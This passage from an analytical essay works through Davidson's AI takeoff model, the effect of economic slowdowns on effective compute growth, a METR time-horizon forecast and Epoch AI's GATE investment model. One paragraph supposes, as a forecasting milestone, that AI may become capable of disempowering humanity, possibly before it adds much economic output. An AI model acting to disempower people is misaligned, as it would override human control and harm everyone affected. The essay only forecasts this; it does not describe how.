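Output growth accelerates first. Between ten and five years before full automation, it rises by a factor of two and a half, while growth in software and FLOP per dollar rises by only about a fifth. Software and FLOP per dollar are already growing fast because of human investment, and they respond to extra research only as it accumulates, whereas automating part of the production of goods raises output immediately. In the last two years, the order reverses. Between two years and one year before full automation, software growth rises sixfold, growth in FLOP per dollar about fourfold, and output growth a little over threefold. By then AI is doing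 most of the research, while shortages of machines and buildings hold back output.

However, output may take the early lead only because the model has no lag between developing AI and deploying it, which Davidson says makes its GWP growth rates too high. He expects only short lags in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and no wary customers. With realistic lags, the rise to 8% output growth would come later, and software and hardware might well speed up first.

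Faster output growth looks like a modest part of the acceleration in effective compute. Chip spending grows at 22% a year, plus one percentage point for each point by which output growth exceeds its usual 3%. Five years before full automation, output growth is about five points above that rate, and software, FLOP per dollar and chip spending together grow at roughly 82% a year, so those five points are about 6% of the total. The same calculation gives around 16% two years before full automation and 14% one year before. It leaves out the slower effects of output on research and uses GWP growth rates that Davidson considers too high.

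A slide presentation of the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, supports the same conclusion. It estimates that effective compute in the largest run grew by about one order of magnitude a year over the previous decade, with half of that growth coming from rising spending. While AI crosses the gap, growth rises to 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, with 0.8 from better algorithms and only 0.3 from spending. The share from spending, the component most directly linked to output, therefore falls from half to less than a quarter. The median gap is 3.5 orders of magnitude, so takeoff again lasts about three years. In the aggressive case, AI crosses a gap of one order of magnitude at two orders a year, so takeoff lasts half a year. In the conservative case, it crosses a gap of eight orders of magnitude at half an order a year, so takeoff lasts sixteen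 years.

Near the end of takeoff, software progress hardly depends on growth in output. Davidson gives an example in which 20,000 researchers double software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If the next doubling is a hundred times harder by the time AI can do all the research, it takes 4 million researcher-years. A hundred million AI researchers would supply that in about two weeks, though he allows a month. Unless people deliberately slowed down, he expected AI to go from matching professionals at every cognitive task to far surpassing them in under a year, even if a shortage of computing for experiments held research back.

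Takeoff can also be measured by economic output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four full years before it first doubles within one year. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson compares how long each doubling of output takes with how long the previous one took. Between 1100 and 1913, each doubling took between a third and a half as long as the one before, and since 1913 the doublings have shortened less. Davidson's best guess for the AI transition was that a couple of doublings would each take a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and later ones slightly more than half as long. He also gave more than a 20% chance that a single doubling would take less than an eighth as long as the one before.

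The report's other measure is the time for output growth to rise from 5% to 20%. Interpolating between the columns of the table above gives about five years, from nearly eight years before full automation to about three years before it.

### Which inputs matter most

To rank the inputs, Davidson and Epoch AI moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the rest fixed. Davidson lists the most important for takeoff speed in this order:

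1. the effective compute needed for full automation
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the penalty for many researchers working in parallel
4. returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how far unautomated tasks hold back research
7. how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run

The first two affect output because they determine when AI can do each task. The other five are all about AI or AI research. The list doesn't include how far capital limits output or how fast chip spending grows after wake-up. Disagreeing with Davidson about the rest of the economy would therefore change his takeoff forecast much less than disagreeing with him about software research.

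Part of this result comes from the model's design, though. In the model, investment doesn't depend on what AI earns, and varying one input at a time can't show how much that missing connection matters.

Epoch AI calls the ranking the result of a "superficial sensitivity analysis". *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer's answers to a questionnaire Davidson sent to readers of his draft, explains a weakness of the method. An input may matter little when all the others are at their best-guess values but a great deal when they are not. The reviewer asks for effects averaged over the other inputs' possible values, and for tests that vary two inputs together. Output could be one input affected by this weakness, because a larger economy may make little difference when training is cheap but more when training is so expensive that chip spending reaches its cap.

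### Odd effects of the effective FLOP gap

Widening the gap can also make wake-up arrive earlier in the model. Suppose you learn that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more training than you thought, say because they require long practice by trial and error, but your view of the easiest 20% doesn't change. You would raise the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 operations, which widens the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven. In the model, wake-up then arrives about two and a half years earlier.

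The cause is a shortcut in the code, which spaces all the automation thresholds by fixed powers of the gap, so a wider gap also stretches the range below 20%. In this example, the threshold for automating 6% of tasks, where wake-up happens, drops about tenfold. As a result, assuming that the hardest tasks are harder makes investors increase their spending years sooner. Rewriting the code so that the lower thresholds depend only on the 20% level leaves the timing of wake-up unchanged and lengthens takeoff from 8.6 years to 11.

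Davidson defends the shortcut by arguing that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too. This is a reasonable first guess, but the spacing doesn't match his own view. He expected the range from 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as wide as the range from 20% to 100%, yet in the best-guess scenario the code puts the easiest tasks only two orders of magnitude below the 20% level. The objection bears directly on the output link because wake-up sets the date when chips and research begin to take a faster-growing share of output.

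Davidson also draws a general conclusion from the gap: for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff comes earlier. A wider gap lowers the requirement for early AI, which then has longer to help with research. This holds in the model if nothing else changes, but whatever makes takeoff slow in reality may also make early AI less helpful. The model gives a slower and later takeoff if the gap widens to seven orders of magnitude, ρ in research changes from −0.5 to −1.25, and longer thinking can't substitute for training. With ρ at −1.25, automating half of research tasks can raise research at most 3.5-fold, rather than eightfold. The conclusion therefore depends on the causes of a slow takeoff being unrelated to how much early AI helps, which Davidson doesn't argue for.

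The evidence for the size of the gap also drew criticism. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to using the range of human skill within one activity, such as Go, because AI had already passed the best players at some activities before it could begin on others. The relevant gap is between the easiest and hardest valuable tasks across the whole economy. The comparison of brain size and IQ gives at best a minimum for this gap, and when several pieces of evidence each give a minimum, the estimate should use the highest rather than the average. The reviewer thinks the gap could exceed eight orders of magnitude, which would mean a takeoff of ten years or more at the five-year scenario's average speed.

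The same reviewer doubts that software simply multiplies physical computing. The move from LSTMs to transformers, two designs for language models, brought gains that grew with the size of the training run. On the reviewer's figures, the computing an LSTM needs to match a transformer rises as the 1.18th power of the transformer's computing. The transformer's advantage would therefore grow about 150-fold between runs of 10^24 and 10^36 operations, which a fixed multiplier would miss. If this is typical, it also strengthens the output link, because each point of growth in compute spending would add 1.18 points to the growth of effective compute rather than one. After three such advances, it would add about 1.6 points. But the exponent comes from one comparison of two designs, and the reviewer extends it across twelve orders of magnitude.

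### Investment, lags and missing inputs

Davidson concedes that assuming investment is a weakness of the model, since firms may fail to capture the value AI creates and then be unable to raise money for training runs much above about $5 billion, even after investors take AI seriously. This weakness bears most directly on economic output, because if revenue paid for chips, smaller output gains than expected would slow chip spending well before any cap did. Epoch AI's later GATE model lets investors choose how much to spend. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE, Greenblatt considers it better than earlier models at representing how money from automation pays for new chip factories.

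Deployment lags weaken the same link. Davidson replies in part that his one-year limit on adoption already narrows the gap. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that a narrower gap shortens takeoff in a different way from a real delay. Growth can accelerate without limit only if the delay between an invention and its use shrinks towards zero, so a fixed delay of even a few months would eventually hold it back.

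Davidson accepts that AI's effect on output could lag far behind its capability. The model predicts how long after AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to output it will become capable of disempowering humanity. Davidson expected this gap to be many years shorter than the model predicts, and thought AI might even become capable of disempowering humanity before it added that much output. In that case the extra output would arrive too late to pay for much of takeoff.

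In the model, workers also move to new tasks the moment AI takes over their old ones. That is realistic for a tool that writes part of a programmer's code, but not for AI that drives lorries, because the drivers can't all find equally productive work at once. Davidson thinks this matters more for the general economy than for AI research, where he doesn't expect AI to take over whole jobs so abruptly. If he is right, adding a delay before workers take up new tasks would reduce the extra output from automation but have little effect on software progress.

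Kannegieter offers five independent arguments for longer timelines. One is that measured GDP may rise less than the model predicts, so an automation wave that doubles output in the model might raise measured GDP by only half. Davidson replied that investment can grow even if output doesn't, because its share of output can rise, and Kannegieter accepts this as part of the answer. The reply holds as long as that share is far below its cap, and it is consistent with output's low rank among the inputs.

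Kannegieter also argues that competition and secrecy will make AI research unusually wasteful. As a best guess, Davidson raises yearly research effort to the power 0.7, so doubling the effort speeds progress by about 62%. Lowering the power to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 in the best-guess scenario, and by two or three years with more aggressive inputs. But at 0.1, doubling the effort speeds progress by only 7%, which seems too pessimistic for AI that speeds up each researcher's work instead of adding researchers who duplicate each other's work. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect hardware more directly. Kannegieter estimates that losing the chipmaker TSMC would cause a delay of about 20 months, however much money the rest of the world had to spend.

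Another of the five arguments is that AI might run short of good training data, partly because text written by AI is filling the internet, and copyright cases could restrict what remains. Davidson accepts the point and suggests that a better framework might have a gap that developers could cross with either more computing or better data. Takeoff would be slower if data took a long time to gather and faster if it didn't. Until someone models this, it's unclear how far richer investors could solve the problem by paying people to produce data.

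Automation also creates new tasks, but the model counts only tasks that existed in 2020. AI that could do all of these might still leave people with plenty of work, and output growth would then stay well below the figures in the last column of the doubling-time table. Davidson proposes lowering ρ and including any new tasks in the training requirement. But the requirement would then depend on which tasks exist when AI meets it, and therefore on how long takeoff lasts, which the model is supposed to calculate.

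Parts of the model can be tested well before 2043. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests starting the simulation in 2012 to see how well it reproduces the following decade, or identifying surprising predictions for around 2027. The reviewer compares the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, but still thinks it is close to the best anyone can do with this kind of analysis.

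## A slowdown in output growth, worked through the linked variables

A version of Davidson's loop simple enough to solve by hand gives a rough idea of how much, and how soon, a slower world economy would slow AI. The four cases below are original calculations that use his estimates of research returns, not results from the Full Takeoff Model.

The loop combines the accounting identity with the research law, taking r as 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software:

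g(effective compute) = g(compute spending) + 5 × g(cumulative hardware research) + 1.25 × g(cumulative software research)

Each kind of spending is a share of GWP. The main simplification is that real research input grows as fast as research budgets. If output grows by 3% a year and the shares stay the same, so does the amount of research. This gives output more influence than it has in the Full Takeoff Model, where the number of researchers doesn't depend on output. The simplified loop also leaves out research by AI and keeps r constant.

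### Constant shares of output

Suppose the world always spends the same fractions of its output on chips, hardware research and software research. Chip spending then grows as fast as GWP. In the long run cumulative research does too, because the sum of a budget that has always grown by 3% a year also grows by 3% a year. Adding the three terms gives:

long-run g(effective compute) = (1 + 5 + 1.25) × g(GWP) = 7.25 × g(GWP)

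If output growth falls from 3% to 2% a year, effective compute growth falls from 21.75% to 14.5% a year, and effective compute takes 4.8 years to double instead of 3.2. Hardware research accounts for five of the 7.25 points lost. Both rates of effective compute growth are low by the standards of recent AI because this case rules out any rise in AI's share of the economy.

Most of the loss in effective compute growth takes decades to appear. When output growth drops from 3% to 2%, chip spending slows immediately, but cumulative research is still growing at 3%. Effective compute growth therefore falls only to 2 + 6.25 × 3, or 20.75%, at first.

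To find how long the rest takes, measure research in units of the annual budget at the moment of the slowdown. A budget that has always grown by 3% has built up a stock of 1/0.03, or 33.3 years of research at the current rate. After t years of 2% growth, the annual budget is e^(0.02t), and the world has added 50 × (e^(0.02t) − 1) to the stock. The growth rate of the stock is the annual budget divided by the stock:

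g(cumulative research) = e^(0.02t) / [33.3 + 50 × (e^(0.02t) − 1)] = 1 / [50 − 16.7 × e^(−0.02t)]

This starts at 1/33.3, or 3%, and gradually approaches 1/50, or 2%. It reaches the halfway point of 2.5% after 25.5 years, when e^(−0.02t) is 0.6 and the denominator is 40.

| Years after the slowdown | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of effective compute | Effective compute compared with no slowdown |
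|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 20.75% | 100% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 19.9% | 93% |
| 10 | 2.75% | 19.2% | 83% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 17.7% | 50% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 16.2% | 15% |

After ten years the world is about one year behind where it would have been, and after 25 years it is about four years behind. In the first decade, more than half of the shortfall comes from buying fewer chips. Later, most of it comes from having done less research.

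The lag depends mainly on how fast research is growing, so models of the same form can have lags of decades or of months. Once the growth rate of cumulative research is near its new value, the remaining difference halves in about the time that the annual research budget takes to double. That is 35 years at 2% growth and four years at 17%. Faster growth shortens the lag because old research soon becomes a small part of the total.

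The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that duplicated research delays the response to a change in budgets without changing the eventual growth rate, once the fitted r allows for the duplication. If doubling the number of researchers multiplies their yearly output by only 2^0.7, the 25 years become 36. A slump in chip purchases also takes several years to affect the whole stock of chips in use, so the immediate one-point fall in the table is slightly too abrupt for a developer that trains on chips of all ages.

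### Rising shares and their caps

Davidson assumes that spending on the largest training run grows 97% a year just after wake-up. Output growth accounts for only 3 points of this, chips' rising share of output for 19, and the run's rising fraction of the world's chips for 75. If output grows at 2% instead of 3%, and the share and the fraction rise as before, spending on the run grows at 96%.

| Stage | Spending growth for the largest run, output at 3% | Output at 2% | Part of spending growth lost |
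|---|---|---|---|
| Just after wake-up | 97% | 96% | 1% |
| The run's fraction of world computing has peaked | 22% | 21% | 5% |
| Chips' share of GWP has peaked too | 3% | 2% | 33% |

Research budgets are also taking a rising share of output. In the simplified loop, a one-point drop in output growth lowers growth in hardware research from 17% to 16% and growth in software research from 25% to 24%. Effective compute growth eventually falls by 7.25 points, as before, but from about 138% instead of 21.75%.

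Slower output growth has little effect over a takeoff lasting a few years. Suppose that at wake-up cumulative hardware research is growing at 5% a year and cumulative software research at 20%. After five years of output growth at 2% instead of 3%, the world buys 4.9% fewer chips a year, FLOP per dollar is 3.9% lower and software is 2.5% lower. Together these reduce effective compute by about 11%. But the largest run's effective compute still grows more than 500-fold in those five years, assuming that its fraction of the world's chips can rise tenfold. By then it is growing at 93% a year, so making up the missing 11% takes about six weeks.

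With constant shares, the same slowdown leaves effective compute only 7% lower after five years, but making that up takes over four months. A rising share makes everything grow so fast that the loss takes little time to make up, though it doesn't reduce the percentage loss.

This protection lasts only while the shares can rise. The largest training run loses its extra growth first. If its share of the world's computing can rise ten to a hundredfold, as Davidson expected for 2030, growth of 75% a year would reach that limit in three to six years. Chip spending can keep rising as a share of GWP for longer. World semiconductor revenue was about $550 billion when he wrote, a little over 0.5% of GWP. That share, growing at 19% a year, would take about 15 years to reach his cap of 10%.

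Once research budgets also reach their caps, growth in effective compute depends increasingly on output growth over the following decades. Suppose cumulative research of both kinds is growing at 15% a year when every share stops rising. Ten years later, effective compute is growing at 49% a year if output grows at 3%, and at 45% if output grows at 2%. After twenty years the figures are 36% and 32%. The slower economy thus removes about 8% of the growth rate after ten years and 13% after twenty, and the reduction eventually approaches a third.

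Slower output growth might not reduce chip purchases even by one point before then. Davidson expected supply, rather than willingness to pay, to limit investment. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of someone who wants $100 billion worth of AI chips when NVIDIA's data-centre revenue is about $10 billion a year. Manufacturers couldn't make that many chips in time at any price. If factories are already running at full capacity, slightly poorer buyers might bid less for the same chips. Chip production would then keep growing at 22%, and the damage from the slowdown would come later. The share of GWP would have to grow at 20% instead of 19%, and the cap would arrive about nine months sooner.

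### A permanent 5% loss of output

A recession can also lower output without changing its later growth rate. Suppose GWP drops by 5% and then grows at 3% again, always 5% below its old path. With constant shares, the eventual loss is:

0.95^7.25 = 0.69

Effective compute ends up 31% below its old path, which at 21.75% growth is a permanent delay of 1.7 years. A quicker way to find the delay is to start from output, which at 5% lower is where it would have been 1.7 years earlier. Everything that depends on output in fixed proportions eventually falls behind by the same 1.7 years. Changing r would change the 31% but not the delay.

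At first, effective compute is only 5% lower, because the world buys 5% fewer chips but still has all its past research. Cumulative research approaches its new path slowly, with half the shortfall appearing after 23 years. Effective compute is 12% below its old path after ten years and 20% below after 25.

A recession followed by a full recovery does much less harm. If output stays 5% below its path for two years and then returns, the world loses a tenth of a year's research from an accumulated stock of about 35 years' research. Once chip purchases recover, effective compute is less than 2% below its original path, or about one month behind, and the gap shrinks as new research accumulates.

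If the loss is permanent but shares are rising at the pace Davidson assumes after wake-up, effective compute still ends up 31% lower, provided r stays the same and the shares keep rising for long enough. At 138% growth, this is a delay of only about three months. A 5% fall in output would be a severe recession for the world economy, so only something much worse would move his forecast dates by more than their margin of error, unless investors also cut AI's share of spending.

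### When AI raises output

In the first three cases, output affects AI but AI has no effect on output. Now suppose that 1% more effective compute adds 0.05% to GWP, and let a be the output growth that owes nothing to AI. With constant shares, long-run growth is:

g(GWP) = a + 0.05 × g(effective compute) = a + 0.05 × 7.25 × g(GWP)

The product 0.05 × 7.25, or 0.36, is the loop gain, the growth that returns to output after one pass through the loop, per unit of initial output growth. Solving the equation gives:

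g(GWP) = a / (1 − loop gain) = 1.57 × a

If output is growing at 3%, AI supplies 1.1 points of that and everything else (a) supplies 1.9. If a falls by one point, effective compute growth eventually falls by 7.25 points. That takes another 0.36 points off output growth, which slows effective compute again and takes off a further 0.13, and so on. These reductions, including the initial one-point fall, add up to about 1.6 points, so output growth falls from 3% to 1.4% and effective compute growth falls from 21.75% to 10.4%.

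The extra loss appears very slowly. In the first year, only chip spending has changed, so the gain is just 0.05 and output growth falls by 1.05 points. The rest of the loss comes as cumulative research grows more slowly. Its growth rate takes about 40 years to fall halfway to its new value, compared with 25 years without the feedback. The feedback makes the eventual slowdown larger but also more gradual, because research budgets end up growing even more slowly and so take longer to outweigh the old stock of research.

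As the loop gain approaches one, the eventual effect of a small shock grows without limit. The table starts from output growth of 3% and lowers a by 0.1 points.

| GWP added by 1% more effective compute | Loop gain | Fall in output growth after 20 years (points) | Eventual fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.10% | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.12% | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
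| 0.13% | 0.94 | 0.18 | 1.74 |

The last column rises so steeply because nearly all growth comes from the loop when the gain is high. At a gain of 0.94, only 0.17 of the 3 percentage points of growth come from outside the loop, and a shock of 0.1 points removes more than half of that. But after twenty years, the two highest gains in the table have almost the same effect. At a gain of 0.94, the adjustment has a half-life of about 350 years, so using the eventual multiplier to forecast the next two decades would overstate the slowdown nearly tenfold.

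When 1% more effective compute adds about 0.14% to GWP, the loop gain reaches one and no steady growth rate exists. Each pass through the loop returns at least as much growth as went in, so output keeps accelerating until something weakens the loop. In that case, a fall in *a* delays the acceleration instead of settling the economy at a lower growth rate.

In Davidson's simple production function, a 1% increase in effective compute raises output by a percentage equal to half the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI has automated. An effect of 0.05% therefore corresponds to automating 10% of tasks, and 0.14% to about 28%. If firms also expand their machines and buildings in step with output, the long-run effect doubles, and the loop gain reaches one when about 14% of tasks are automated. Bottlenecks from the remaining tasks raise these thresholds, while AI that does research lowers them. The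 thresholds assume constant shares of output, so they don't describe the years just after wake-up.

A loop gain above one may not last, because r falls to zero as chips approach their physical limit. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, r falls by a fixed amount for every tenfold improvement in FLOP per dollar. Suppose 1% more effective compute adds 0.15% to GWP, so the loop gain is 1.09. The loop gain drops below one when r for hardware falls from 5 to 4.4. If chips start a millionfold below the physical limit, this happens after FLOP per dollar has improved only about fivefold. The acceleration could continue only if AI took over more tasks in the meantime, increasing its effect on output.

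### What a research budget buys

A research budget that grows by 3% buys less than 3% more research, because part of the increase goes on higher pay for the same researchers. The calculation so far leaves this out. If pay rises more slowly when output does, a given budget buys more research than it otherwise would, so the slowdown reduces research by less than the loop suggests.

The size of the reduction depends on why output has slowed. In the extreme case, research needs only people, and output growth of 3% consists of 1% population growth and 2% growth in output per person, with pay also rising by 2%. The values of r also change, because the same past progress came from a smaller increase in research. Davidson's GPU estimate divided 28% progress by 5.4% growth in research. Subtracting two points from the growth in research to account for rising pay raises r from about 5 to about 8. The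 same adjustment raises r for software to about 1.4.

| What happens | Growth of chip spending | Growth in the number of researchers | Long-run growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3% | 1% | 12.4% |
| Output per person grows 1 point more slowly | 2% | 1% | 11.4% |
| Population stops growing | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The same slowdown in world output growth lowers effective compute growth by one percentage point if it comes from slower productivity growth, but by more than ten if it comes from the population no longer growing. Slower productivity growth shrinks the research budget relative to its old path, but it lowers everyone's pay too, so the number of researchers is unaffected. When the population stops growing, the number of researchers stops growing too. The resulting loss would come extremely slowly, though. If a stock of research had always grown by 1% a year, its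 growth would take a century to slow to 0.5%.

Real research falls between these extremes. Laboratories also buy equipment and computing, whose prices don't rise in line with wages, so budgets matter more than the table suggests. The number of AI researchers can grow for a long time even while the population shrinks, because people can move into AI from other fields. The figure of 7.25 is probably too high for a slowdown in productivity and may be too low for a permanent fall in population growth.

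Unlike a slowdown in output growth alone, a financial crisis might reduce both output and the share of it that investors spend on AI. After wake-up, the rise in that share accounts for 19 of the 22 percentage points of annual growth in chip spending. If the share stopped rising for one year, chip spending would fall as far behind as if output growth had been one point lower for 19 years. Over a few years, chip spending therefore depends far more on whether investors keep raising AI's share than on output growth.

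The effect of lower spending also depends on prices. The *Takeoff speeds report* counts real inputs, so if all AI researchers' salaries double but their number stays the same, software investment hasn't risen. If spending falls in a slump partly because salaries and chip prices drop, the fall in dollars overstates the loss of research and computing.

### Published runs with different growth in spending

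*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* reports runs of the Full Takeoff Model with different growth rates for the share of GWP spent on computing. Each run used the same rate before and after wake-up. Faster spending growth raised the maximum speed of takeoff, so a slump that held spending back should lower it.

The essay explains this with its own simple model, in which takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability. Developers can reach that level by spending more, improving chips or improving software. If they rely more on spending, more software improvements remain to be found. The larger training cluster can also run more copies of the finished AI to look for them. In the model, a hundredfold increase in spending allows ten times as many copies, but these do only about three times as much research because many of them duplicate each other's work.

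When developers use up the room for higher spending three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Without the effect of running more copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. The essay says the absolute numbers are illustrative and several parameters are arbitrary, so the direction of the change matters more than its size. The essay also covers a much later stage than the cases above, after AI can do more than 90% of cognitive work.

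A slump would therefore tend to delay takeoff but make its fastest stage less abrupt. But if AI is still a long way off and budgets would reach their maximum before takeoff anyway, a temporary shortfall in spending makes no difference to takeoff's maximum speed. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that the room for a larger training run keeps growing as the world produces more AI chips. If a slump hit training budgets but not chip production, developers would have more room to expand suddenly afterwards, which works against the gentler takeoff.

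*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in computing would affect AI agents. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that the agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months.

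In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve through computing spent on experiments, according to the same kind of research law as in Davidson's model. In the long run this gives:

g(time horizon) = b × (1 + s) × g(research and training compute)

Here b is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, which they estimate at about 0.45. The returns to experiments, s, are about 0.95, a value they take from other work. Because the horizon and computing have both grown at steady rates, they conclude that b is constant. Halving the growth of computing therefore halves the growth of the horizon.

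They ignore the lag in this formula because they put its half-life at only months. A half-life that short fits the rule from the constant-shares case, since computing for AI research has been doubling in months.

As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, with a similar slope in both families. But the line flattened a little at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

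The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can complete them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. These delays are more informative than the dates, which depend on a trend fitted to data up to 2025.

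Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later slips by one year, while one due at the start of 2035 slips by seven. Diminishing returns to training compute lengthen the delays. When the paper fits a curve that flattens as compute rises, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

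Two assumptions affect these results in opposite directions. The main model treats computing as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out AI that speeds up its own software research without more chips. Such AI could make the delays much shorter. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The forecast also assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate regardless of the industry's revenue. If lower spending on chips also reduced hardware research, the delays would gradually lengthen.

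This slowdown comes from a company's budget growing more slowly than before, and it is far larger than the one a slightly weaker economy would cause directly. Doubling every seven months is a growth rate of 119% a year, and OpenAI's computing grew at nearly the same rate. Under the paper's proportional rule, one percentage point less growth in computing would delay a milestone four years away by about twelve days.

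## GATE: a model in which investors choose how much to spend on AI

In the slowdown calculations, AI's share of world output mattered far more over a few years than output growth did, but the share followed an assumed path. In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues describe in *GATE* (2025), the share depends on what AI will earn. A single decision-maker looks ahead and divides each year's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research, and ordinary machines and buildings.

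Economists call this decision-maker a social planner. The planner maximises the welfare of a typical household over time, knows in advance how AI will develop, and collects all the benefits of every investment. Real investors lack this foresight and collect only some of the benefits. Epoch AI chose this set-up to avoid guessing how the market for AI will be organised, so the results show how much would be worth spending under ideal conditions, which may be far from what firms actually spend.

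### How money becomes chips

The first module tracks the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year. Purchases add to this capacity, and failures and obsolescence remove 30% of it each year. Multiplying the capacity by software gives effective compute.

Buying chips quickly is expensive because factories and their suppliers take time to expand. Let x be the chips added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. With the default settings, each chip costs on average this many times its list price (the price of a small order):

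average cost = ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

The 2 is a timescale in years, based on how long chip factories take to build. The 4 sets how steeply costs rise. Economists usually use 2 for ordinary industry, and Epoch AI chose the higher value by judgement, reasoning only that the chip industry must be harder to expand.

| Chips added in a year | Growth of the stock after losses | Average cost per chip | Cost of the last chip |
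|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the stock | 0% | 2.3 times list price | 4.1 times |
| 50% | 20% | 3.75 | 8 |
| 100% | 70% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 170% | 39 | 125 |

The first row looks odd because replacing old chips costs more than twice the list price, even though factories routinely produce replacements. The lower rows show why a rapid increase in spending buys relatively few extra chips. GATE starts with $200 billion a year of compute spending, which by this formula adds 128% to the stock of chips. Spending $25 trillion would add about 545%, so 125 times the money buys only about four times as many chips.

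Ordinary capital has a milder version of the same cost. Adding 10% to the world's machines and buildings in a year costs 5% extra. (Epoch AI's documentation gives an example in which adjustment costs use up about 70% of investment, but by the model's own formula about 73% becomes capital and 27% is lost.)

### How research improves hardware and software

Hardware and software follow the same research law:

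growth of efficiency = θ × (research spending)^λ × (efficiency)^(−φ) × room left

This is the semi-endogenous law in its annual form, with returns r equal to λ/φ. (GATE's φ measures how much harder ideas become to find and is different from the φ in r = 1/(1 − φ).) Epoch AI sets θ so that FLOP per dollar initially grows by 27.5% a year and software by 70%. The last factor starts at one and shrinks to zero as efficiency approaches a ceiling. By default, the ceilings are 100,000 times today's level for hardware and 10,000 times for software, so after a hundredfold gain the factor is 0.6 for hardware and 0.5 for software. Epoch AI calls the software ceiling highly speculative.

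With λ at 0.14, doubling the research budget makes progress only 10% faster. Epoch AI gets 0.14 by multiplying 0.4, an estimate based mainly on the chess program Stockfish, by 0.35, which accounts for extra money partly raising the price of research. Davidson's best guess was that doubling real research effort, rather than dollars, makes progress 62% faster.

The model's documentation lists the returns, r, as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, the same as Davidson's best guesses, but the exponents in the *GATE* paper imply 1.8 and 0.44. The paper's values are lower because it reduces λ to allow for rising research prices but takes φ from a calculation that used the old λ. With constant shares and no ceilings, an extra percentage point of output growth would eventually add about 7.5 points to effective compute growth under the documentation's values and 3.3 under the paper's.

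### Training AI and running it

Each year the planner divides effective compute between training and running AI:

effective compute = compute for training + compute for running

In GATE, all compute used for training adds to a single, continuous run. By default, letting AI think a hundred times longer substitutes for a tenfold increase in training compute, and developers can gain at most 2.5 orders of magnitude this way.

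The second module converts the result into the fraction of tasks AI can do. That fraction stays at 10% until capability reaches the equivalent of a training run of about 10^30.5 operations. It then rises by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase, reaching 100% at 10^36.5. Going from 10% to 100% of tasks thus takes about six orders of magnitude, compared with four to go from 20% to 100% in Davidson's best guess. GATE also covers physical tasks and treats them like any others.

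The compute for running AI then determines how much of each task it does:

digital workers = compute for running the task / compute needed per worker

A digital worker does as much of a task as one person would. It needs 10^15 operations per year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. If the training run is a tenth of the size a task requires, each worker needs a hundred times more operations to do it. Training is a fixed cost that lets AI do more tasks and reduces the operations needed for difficult ones.

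### Output and the planner's choice

In the third module, people and digital workers do the tasks, and a CES function with ρ at −0.65 combines them. This makes bottlenecks slightly worse than Davidson's −0.5 does. World output is then:

output = A × (combined tasks)^0.65 × (ordinary capital)^0.35

A is general productivity, which GATE holds constant. The model therefore leaves out the technical progress that drives most of the growth in output per person, and without AI its economy would eventually grow only as fast as the population, at 0.25% a year. An optional term for land or natural resources is off by default.

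The output then has to cover everything the planner wants:

output = consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + ordinary capital

The planner chooses the amounts that maximize total welfare, discounting future welfare by about 5% a year. An extra dollar is also worth less as people get richer, falling to 37% of its previous value when consumption per person doubles.

No formula gives the best plan, so a computer starts with a guess at a plan covering 160 years and improves it step by step. The program checks that a much simpler plan doesn't do better, but the search can still stop at a plan that isn't the best. In its guide to the online version, Epoch AI advises users to change the parameters slightly when a result looks strange. The paper's appendix still has an unfinished note where it should explain how the program avoids getting stuck on a worse plan.

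### Why the planner spends before AI earns anything

GATE's planner starts spending on AI years before AI can do useful work, because spending early makes full automation arrive sooner. An investor who only reacts to profits would wait until AI could do that work.

A rough calculation shows how much that could be worth. GATE doesn't calculate interest rates, but standard growth theory gives the return that its planner would require:

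required return = 5% + 1.45 × growth of consumption per person

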